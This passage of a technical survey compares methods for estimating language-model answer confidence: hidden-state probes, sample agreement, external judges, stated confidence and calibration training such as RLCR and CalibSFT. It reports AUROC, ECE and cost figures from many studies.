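Response length is an even simpler clue, because models tend to write more on problems that are difficult for them. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how well length alone separated correct from incorrect answers on 500 MATH problems. The AUROC was 0.78 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.70 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for a score based on the highest token probabilities. CoE-C, which uses hidden states without learning from graded examples, scored 0.40 and 0.29, worse than guessing, so access to hidden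 states alone is not enough.

Gnosis shrinks every response to the same size, but its inputs may still contain clues to the original length. Ghasemabadi and Niu don't report how well length alone predicts whether an answer is correct. Length alone would probably not reach 0.95 on their math test, but it could explain part of the gap between Gnosis and token probabilities.

### New problems

A probe has to work on questions other than the ones its makers graded. Zhang and colleagues moved probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model between datasets, including KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems:

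| Trained on | AUROC, GSM8K | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH | ECE, MATH | AUROC, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| AIME | – | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH worked on each other's problems with little loss. On the much harder AIME problems, they ranked answers better than chance, but their ECE was 0.25 or more. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was three times as high. As with external judges, a change in the share of right answers can make calibration much worse without affecting how well the probe ranks answers.

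Other work broadly supports this pattern. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to other datasets in the same domain, especially in math, but not consistently from factual questions to math. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes another hidden-state detector, reports strong transfer between question-answering datasets. It uses AUROC, which measures ranking, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay calibrated.

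#### A math probe on harder contests

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on contest problems harder than its training problems. They trained it on Qwen3 8B's answers to 3,999 MATH problems, with the model's reasoning mode off. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes its final answer. The test used four responses to each of 145 AIME and AMC contest problems.

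They repeated the experiment on a version of the model that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, using a method by Ma and colleagues. For each measure, they compared the probe with the best of the other scores:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other | ECE, probe | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3 8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

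For the ordinary model, the probe was clearly better on both measures than token probabilities, including a recalibrated version. Its ECE of 0.083 overstates its miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated method could have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance on 580 answers. The researchers didn't ask the ordinary model to state its confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would have beaten the model's stated confidence.

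After calibration training, the probe still ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence did, but stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE once recalibrated. Sarfati and colleagues give the difference as 0.040 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.074), although the two ECEs they report differ by only 0.018. On easier MATH problems like those used in training, recalibrated stated confidence could also be better calibrated than the probe. The probe ranked answers better for both models, but whether it was better calibrated depended on the model and the alternative.

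To check that the probe was not exploiting an accident of the data, they trained other probes on random grades or on activations matched to the wrong answers. Those probes ranked no better than chance.

Their main experiments used forecasting questions with short written answers, such as the venue of a court hearing. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast, a probe and stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Because the two rank answers so similarly, recalibrating stated confidence might remove most of the difference in ECE. Probes that learned which tokens to focus on were persistently overconfident, while probes that measured how activations vary together across the response were much better calibrated.

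### Larger models from the same family

Gnosis can also score answers from models it wasn't trained on. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a copy on Qwen3 1.7B and used it on the larger Qwen3 4B-Thinking. They compared it with the copy trained on the larger model's own answers:

| Test | AUROC, small model's copy | AUROC, own copy | ECE, small model's copy | ECE, own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
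| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The copy from the small model ranked answers almost as well, but its ECE on math and MMLU-Pro was more than three times as high. Differences in accuracy may partly explain this. Among the math problems they answered, the small model got 48% right and the larger one 71%, so a probe calibrated to the small model's accuracy would score the larger model's answers too low. But accuracy differed similarly on TriviaQA (38% and 54%), and calibration carried over there.

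This kind of transfer could remove the need to generate training answers with a large model, at least when only the ranking matters. It works best between models that write in a similar style. Gnosis did worse when moved from a model that reasons at length to one that doesn't, and it isn't offered as a judge for unrelated models.

### Scores before the answer is finished

Probes can also give a score partway through a response. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. It was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to that answer, 69% accurate halfway through and 79% accurate at the end. Its ECE was lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way through, so its calibration stopped improving well before its accuracy did.

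Gnosis was trained only on complete responses but also works on incomplete ones. Given the first 40% of a math response, it was as accurate as the final-token probe and the Qwen-based Skywork model were when given the whole response. A system could use such early scores to abandon a failing attempt or pass the question to a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning once their probe's score for an intermediate answer was high enough, which saved 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

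Part of this early signal must come from the question's difficulty, because some probes work before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that simple probes on activations from before the answer predicted success on math and coding tasks much better than features such as the question's length. The probes captured what was difficult for that model, which differed from what people found difficult. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting experiments, probes that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the probe used near the end of the reasoning. *DRIFT* found that the question alone was often enough to beat earlier detectors, though reading the answer worked better.

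A probe that detected only difficulty wouldn't help us choose between two answers to the same question, just as the scores in Xia and colleagues' simulation wouldn't. The rise from 65% to 79% suggests that probes also detect something about the particular attempt. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, instead of pooling answers to easy and hard problems.

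Speed is a clearer advantage. Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per response whether the limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, making it 37 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter reward model at the shorter limit and 99 times as fast at the longer one. These figures cover only the scoring. An attention map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million entries for each head, and fast inference software usually avoids storing such maps, so collecting them for Gnosis could add overhead. A probe that uses only hidden states avoids this problem. Most users of closed models can't use either kind of probe, because commercial interfaces generally don't provide activations.

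## Which method does best on the same questions, and does combining them help?

A fair comparison would score the same answers using the model's own confidence, an external judge and agreement among samples, on both math and open-ended questions. Each published comparison leaves something out. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested judges but not agreement. Three studies tested agreement but no external judge: *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025), *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026). *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) covers agreement and uses a separate model, but that model predicts success from the question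 alone.

| Study | Own confidence | Agreement | External judge | Tests | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Token probabilities | Yes | Yes | Math and open QA | AUROC, F1 |
| Ghasemabadi and Niu | Token probabilities, probes | No | Yes | Math and open QA | ECE, AUROC |
| Zollo and colleagues | Token probabilities, stated, probe | Yes | No | Math and open QA | ECE, AUROC |
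| Xiao, Dou and colleagues | Token probabilities, P(True), hidden states | Yes | No | Math and open QA | ECE, AUROC |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Token probabilities, stated | Not on math | No | Math and open QA | ECE, AUROC |
| *Confidence Before Answering* | Stated, probe | Yes | Sees only the question | Math and open QA | AUROC, and ECE except for agreement |
| Del and colleagues | Stated | Yes | No | Math, no open QA | AUROC |

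None of the seven studies reports expected calibration error (ECE) for the model's own confidence, external judges and agreement among samples on both math and question-answering tests. A 2026 study that does may exist, but none is easy to find. The only direct comparison of external judges with agreement uses old models, and it measures how well each method ranks answers rather than calibration.

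### Judges against agreement and token probabilities

Bouchard and Chauhan made that comparison with UQLM, their open-source toolkit for confidence scores. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six tests: GSM8K and SVAMP for math, NQ-Open and PopQA for open-ended questions, and two multiple-choice tests. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered every question once, then 15 more times. The agreement scores compare the first answer with the other 15. Some count exact matches, and others use a small language model to estimate whether two answers contradict each other or mean the same thing. Two models also judged each answer, the one that wrote it and a different one.

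The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of method on Gemini's answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the method accepts.

| Kind of score | GSM8K | SVAMP | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Judge | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

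Judges came last on all four tests. The gap was widest on SVAMP, where the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.88 and the better judge, Gemini grading its own answers, had 0.51. Of the SVAMP answers that the judge in the table accepted, 71% were right, compared with 70% of all answers, so its verdicts were almost useless. Accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 0.82.

These judges could reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which gives three possible scores. The prompt also told them not to answer the question again and to write nothing but the verdict, so they couldn't redo a calculation or write out a check of each step, which is how a judge would normally find an error in a math problem. Both models are also long out of date, and Bouchard and Chauhan say that newer judges or other prompts might do better. In Ghasemabadi and Niu's tests, for example, Gemini 2.5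 Pro ranked Qwen3 1.7B's TriviaQA answers far better than token probabilities did. The UQLM results are therefore good evidence against verdict-only judging with three levels, but not against judges in general.

UQLM's results don't include ECE, but one of them suggests overconfidence. On NQ-Open, Gemini's answers with an agreement score above 0.6 were right 63% of the time. Unless nearly all of those scores were just above 0.6, they were too high on average.

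No score was best on every test. The minimum token probability was among the best scores on NQ-Open but near the bottom on GSM8K, so a developer who chose a score for its results on one kind of question could do badly on another.

### Calibration on math and factual questions

Zollo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of calibration. They tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K and PolyMath, a set of math problems in several languages. Six of the models also answered factual questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and WebQuestions. Each test had 1,000 questions, and each score applied to a single answer. They measured agreement as the share of 100 further samples that matched that answer. For comparison, they trained a probe on half of 400 graded answers and recalibrated it on the other half.

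| Score | ECE, math | ECE, question answering | Brier score, all tests | AUROC, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Recalibrated probe | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

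Agreement and the probe were equally well calibrated on math. Their calibration errors are about as large as chance alone could produce on 600 test questions, so both may be close to perfectly calibrated there. On question answering, the probe's ECE was less than half that of agreement, probably because models often repeat the same wrong fact across samples. But agreement ranked answers much better overall and had the best Brier score.

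Stated confidence did badly even though the researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for it. The ranking of methods can change on other tasks. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had models grade students' work, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated verdicts.

Token probabilities were a worse measure of confidence when taken from the final answer alone, probably because the reasoning had usually determined the answer already. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) likewise found that probabilities from the full reasoning helped separate right from wrong math answers.

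*Confidence Before Answering* makes a rough comparison between a probe and a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both learned from math problems to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B, after further training on math, would answer correctly. The probe's ECE was 0.12 on math and 0.21 on factual questions, compared with 0.24 and 0.26 for the separate model and 0.46 and 0.58 for stated confidence. The separate model saw only the questions, and a judge that could read the answers might have done better.

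#### Five samples, ten samples and one small model

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on about 500 to 1,000 questions per test. Their hybrid score, CoCoA, multiplies the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability by the answer's average dissimilarity from ten other samples. A lower score means more confidence. For example, a sequence probability of 0.51 and an average dissimilarity of 0.2 give a score of 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13.

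| Score | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.309 | 0.700 | 0.335 | 0.548 |
| Sequence probability | 0.147 | 0.841 | 0.104 | 0.838 |
| Agreement, five samples | 0.134 | 0.793 | – | – |
| CoCoA | 0.167 | 0.841 | 0.081 | 0.786 |

Stated confidence was clearly the worst. On GSM8K it averaged 98.8%, although only 65% of the answers were right. The other differences in ECE are too small to mean much, since chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.045 on 500 questions.

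The scores for sequence probability and CoCoA also depend on the other questions in the test set, because the researchers scaled them from 0 to 1 by giving 1 to the least uncertain answer in the set, 0 to the most uncertain 2%, and values in between to the rest. Agreement here is the average similarity between pairs of samples, not the share of votes for one answer. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by sequence probability were right, compared with 51% of those scored by agreement, so the two methods didn't score the same answers.

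The table leaves out stated confidence combined over five samples because its GSM8K figures are inconsistent. With separately drawn samples, accuracy was 78% and average confidence was 47%, so the ECE should be at least 0.31, but the reported ECE is 0.145.

#### EAGLE

Xiao, Dou and colleagues compared agreement with several self-assessments, including their own method, EAGLE, which asks a model to rate its answer from 0 to 9. EAGLE averages the raw scores for each digit across several of the model's last layers, instead of using only the final one, then converts the averages to probabilities and takes the expected rating. If the probabilities are 0.5 for 9, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 3, the expected rating is 7.2, or 0.80 after dividing by nine. Using only the most likely digit would give 9, or 1 after the same division.

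These are the ECEs. The token score is a sequence likelihood that gives more weight to relevant tokens:

| Model and test | Agreement | P(True) | Token score | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B, TriviaQA | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.674 | 0.221 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, TriviaQA | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
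| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.254 | 0.251 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.012 |

EAGLE had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight rows, but it did much less well at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.017 but its AUROC was only 0.615. Its scores may cluster near the model's average accuracy. Averaging over layers and digits tends to pull extreme ratings towards the middle, and the researchers tuned the method's settings on graded training questions, which may have brought the average close to the right level. A Brier skill score would show how much EAGLE improves on giving every answer the same confidence, but the researchers report only ECE and AUROC.

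The agreement scores are also suspiciously weak, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 in Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests of a smaller Llama model. P(True) had a lower ECE than agreement in six of the eight rows, usually by a small margin, but a better implementation of agreement might reverse that result.

### Why two different scores rank answers better

Del and colleagues tested how much a second kind of score adds. They drew ten responses to each question from three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 30B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, on 17 tasks. A program repeatedly picked one to eight of the ten responses and took a majority vote. The combined score is simple:

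combined = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

The average covers only the samples that gave the winning answer. If both of two samples answer 42, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.925. If they disagree and the program picks the answer with 90% confidence, the score is (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70.

On the three math tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Score | GSM8K | AIME | MMLU-Pro math | Average |
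|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.814 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.707 | 0.900 | 0.776 | 0.794 |
| Both, two samples | 0.777 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Both, eight samples | 0.824 | 0.941 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

On average, combining stated confidence and agreement over two samples worked better than using either one over eight. The advantage is less clear on individual tasks. On GSM8K, the combination only matched stated confidence over eight samples, and on AIME it was no better than agreement over eight. The AIME figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.08, yet they make up a third of the average.

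The combination also helped on science and humanities questions, though less. With two samples, it raised the AUROC from 0.738 for a single stated confidence to 0.802 in science, and from 0.685 to 0.749 in the humanities. Most of these questions were multiple choice.

Four made-up answers show how combining scores can help:

| Answer | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.950 |
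| Right | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.710 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.700 |

Agreement has an AUROC of 0.50 here and stated confidence has 0.75, but their average ranks the answers perfectly because each score offsets the other's mistake. The model states too much confidence in the third answer, but its samples disagree. Low stated confidence offsets the samples' agreement on the fourth.

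Combining agreement with stated confidence helps partly by breaking ties. Agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence can separate them. With more samples, agreement has more possible values and ranks answers more like stated confidence does. Del and colleagues found that the two rankings were least correlated with few samples and in math, which is where combining the scores helped most. The weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was near zero.

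If both scores make the same mistake, combining them can't help. CoCoA multiplies its two scores, so when every sample gives the same answer and the dissimilarity is close to zero, it assigns very high confidence even if the token probabilities are low. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead. This would flag more errors but also accept fewer right answers.

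Asking the same model to review its reasoning added little. Del and colleagues tested three ways of having each model reread its full reasoning and judge it. On math, the best of the three had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 when the model stated its confidence with its answer. An external judge might add more, because its errors would overlap less with the answering model's, but this experiment didn't include one.

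Agreement looks weaker in these results than in Zollo and colleagues', where its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.635 for stated confidence. This is partly because they drew 100 samples instead of eight, and partly because they scored a single answer instead of the winner of a vote. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. A single wrong answer matches almost none of the other samples, so low agreement makes it easy to detect. A majority vote would already have discarded that answer, leaving only the harder errors that many samples share.

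### Why better ranking can leave calibration poor

In the example with four answers, the combined score ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. It averages 0.77, but half of the answers are wrong, so its ECE is at least 0.27. The mean of a weighted average of two scores lies between their means. For example, if agreement averages 0.90 and stated confidence averages 0.95 on a test with 60% accuracy, any weighted average of the two has an ECE of at least 0.30.

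Del and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their results don't show whether the combined score is usable as a probability. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measured it for a similar combination when a model checked claims. With GPT-4o, a consistency score alone had an ECE of 0.300 on one dataset and 0.273 on another. Adding a score based on token probabilities raised the ECE to 0.335 and 0.304, and made almost no difference on a third dataset. The token score was less well calibrated than the consistency score on all three datasets, so adding it could easily worsen calibration.

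On GSM8K, CoCoA had a slightly lower ECE than sequence probability but a worse AUROC, so better calibration does not guarantee better separation of right and wrong answers. Similarly, in the 50-question comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, averaging ranks gave the lowest ECE but did not correlate with correctness any better than agreement did.

A combination can improve calibration when one score is too high and the other too low. *ECUASₙ* (2026) gives an example from 455 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3.5 4B, with people grading the answers, the results were:

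| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.221 | 0.922 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.152 | 0.877 |
| Stated confidence | 0.258 | 0.744 |

A second set of grades, assigned by a language model, indicates the direction of the errors. The model graded more strictly, which lowered measured accuracy by 3.3 points. With its grades, the error of sequence probability was 0.033 lower and that of the true-or-false score was 0.033 higher, exactly as would happen if sequence probability were underconfident throughout and the true-or-false score overconfident throughout. Their average scores would then be about 0.48 and 0.85, with a midpoint of 0.66, close to the accuracy of 0.70. Averaging the two scores might therefore give a much better calibrated one, but the reported results don't include that test. The choice of grader can also determine which method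 looks better calibrated, since the two errors were almost equal with the language model's grades.

Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble needs graded answers even for ranking. It is a weighted average of agreement scores, token probabilities and judges' verdicts. They tuned the weights on one part of the data and tested the ensemble on another. By AUROC, it ranked first or second on four of the six tests. By F1, it beat the best single kind of score only on GSM8K, with 0.62 against 0.58. It tied on two tests and was slightly worse on three, including PopQA, where it scored 0.49 against 0.53. The F1 comparison is a little unfair to the ensemble, because the best single score on each test is known only afterwards.

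They tuned the weights for AUROC or F1, neither of which measures calibration. They also tried logistic regression, which learns to output probabilities, but most of the individual scores were better at detecting wrong answers. A developer who needs probabilities could combine the scores for ranking and then recalibrate the combined score.

### What each method costs

*Confidence Before Answering* counted the tokens Qwen2.5 7B had to write before a confidence was available. Majority voting took about 9,500 tokens per math problem and 1,700 per factual question. A version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence after its answer took about 840 and 120. Voting ranked factual answers better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.67, but ranked math answers slightly worse (0.80 compared with 0.85). Voting also gave more accurate answers, with 54% correct on math and 33% on factual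 questions, compared with 49% and 25% for the trained model.

Graded answers are different because most of the work of collecting them is done only once. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that isotonic regression was often effective on math with as few as 50 graded answers. The number needed depended on how hard the dataset was, and whether a correction worked on another dataset depended on the model and datasets.

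Zollo and colleagues recalibrate token probabilities without labels. They draw two answers to each of several hundred questions and record whether the two match. They then fit an isotonic regression to estimate how often an answer with a given token probability matches a second sample. If 62 of 100 answers with token probabilities near 0.95 match their second sample, new answers with similar probabilities get a confidence of about 0.62. A single pair gives a noisy measure of agreement, but the noise averages out over many questions. Once the regression is fitted, each new question needs only one answer.

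Recalibrating token probabilities to match agreement reduced their ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 on math and from 0.293 to 0.094 on question answering. The question-answering result is lower than the 0.144 for agreement itself, even though the method learns only from agreement. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel when answers with the same token probability are pooled. Suppose half of these answers have an agreement of 1.0 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have an agreement of 0.4 and are right 60% of the time. Agreement is off by 0.2 in both groups, but giving all the answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. However, the recalibrated token probabilities were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.836 for agreement over 100 samples. When the researchers learned the correction on one math test and used it on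 the other, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without correction.

The relative costs depend on prices, but a made-up budget gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company has 10,000 math questions and its model writes 4,000 tokens per answer at $2 per million tokens, so the answers cost $80. A stronger model judges each answer for 2.5 cents, reading it at $2.50 per million tokens and writing 1,000 tokens at $15 per million. A person grades answers for $2 each.

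| Method | Extra answers | Judge calls | Labels | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on matches | 800 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on labels | 0 | 0 | 50 | $100 |
| Agreement and stated confidence, two samples | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | $80 |
| External judge | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | $250 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 70,000 | 0 | 0 | $560 |
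| Recalibrated probe | 0 | 0 | 400 | $800 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 990,000 | 0 | 0 | $7,920 |

At these prices, a judge costs about as much as three extra samples. It would be better value for long answers from an expensive model, and worse for short factual answers, where another sample costs almost nothing. With ten times as many questions, the judge would cost $2,500 and eight-sample agreement $5,600, but the probe would still cost $800 plus a little computation. If the company already had questions with known answers, a program could do the grading and the probe would be one of the cheapest options.

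Waiting time can matter as much as money. With enough hardware, eight samples can run in parallel and take little longer than one, but a judge can't start until the answer is finished. Probes add very little delay (25 milliseconds for Gnosis).

The company could combine agreement and stated confidence over two samples and recalibrate the result with 50 labels for $180, which is less than the judge costs before recalibration. But 50 labels are too few to check that the correction worked, because chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.04 would take about 600 more labels, or $1,200 at $2 each, which is far more than the confidence scores cost.

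## Can a model be trained to state a calibrated confidence?

A model can state its confidence in a few extra tokens, but without training the stated confidence is usually much too high. Training could correct this once, before anyone uses the model, while extra samples or a judge add computation to every question. For this training, developers need a signal that shows how confident the model should have been in each answer.

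### Why a reward for correctness encourages confident guessing

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program grades the final answer, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the model also states a confidence, the reward doesn't depend on it, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the stated confidence is 10% or 99%.

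Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q = p. Reporting the true probability therefore maximizes the reward. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the rewards are:

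| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

With q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Log loss doesn't have this property. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

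RLCR doesn't discourage guessing, because p² is never negative. It rewards the model for attaching a low confidence to the guess.

### RLCR on math and question answering

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B in two separate runs. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other run used 15,000 math problems. They tested each model on new questions of the kind it had trained on and on five or six other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For comparison, they trained two versions of a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the ECE, using the better classifier in each column:

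| Method | HotpotQA run, HotpotQA | HotpotQA run, other tests | Math run, math | Math run, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The correctness reward left the model stating almost 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. Its ECE fell during training only because it got more answers right. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, it became more overconfident.

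RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the correctness reward (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, and 72.7% against 72.9% on math). On math it was only as well calibrated as the classifier and ranked answers less well (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78), but it doesn't need a second model.

Part of the benefit comes from having the model write an analysis of its doubts before it states its confidence. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained only on correctness to write the same analysis barely helped, reducing its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward matters much more than the prompt.

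On unfamiliar tests, RLCR was an improvement but still poorly calibrated. After the math training run, its average Brier score on the other tests was 0.28. Always predicting each test's average accuracy would have scored 0.25 or less.

### Teaching varied confidence before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They proved that the training update for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that should state 0.4 but does so only once in 1,000 responses will hardly learn to state it.

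This helps explain a weakness they found in RLCR. After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 39% lower on the difficult math test MinervaMath than on MATH problems, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The targets still average 0.6, but they teach the model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

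The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore sample equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses, but it learns the target confidence for all responses, including incorrect ones.

They trained Qwen3 8B on math and tested it on eight math tests and eight others, most of them question-answering tests such as TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA:

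| Training | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone made ranking worse outside math, but combining it with RLCR gave the best results on every measure. Adding CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC on both groups of tests for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. One of these was the method by Ma and colleagues that Sarfati and colleagues used for their math probe experiment.

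### Copying a probe's scores

A probe can supply the target confidence instead. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* described a simple probe that was much better calibrated on factual questions than the model's stated confidence. It then used the probe's confidence to train the model, so that users wouldn't need access to hidden states.

The researchers had Qwen3 14B answer each TriviaQA training question 20 times. In each response, they replaced the stated confidence, and any confidence figure in the reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The probe scored the answer at 0.665, so the researchers changed both mentions of 85 to 66. Another language model then filtered out responses whose wording clashed with the new number. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the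 model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

They compared the probe's scores with two other targets, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The "new tests" are EntityQuestions (about facts from a database), NQ-Open and SimpleQA Verified:

| Target confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new tests | AUROC, new tests |
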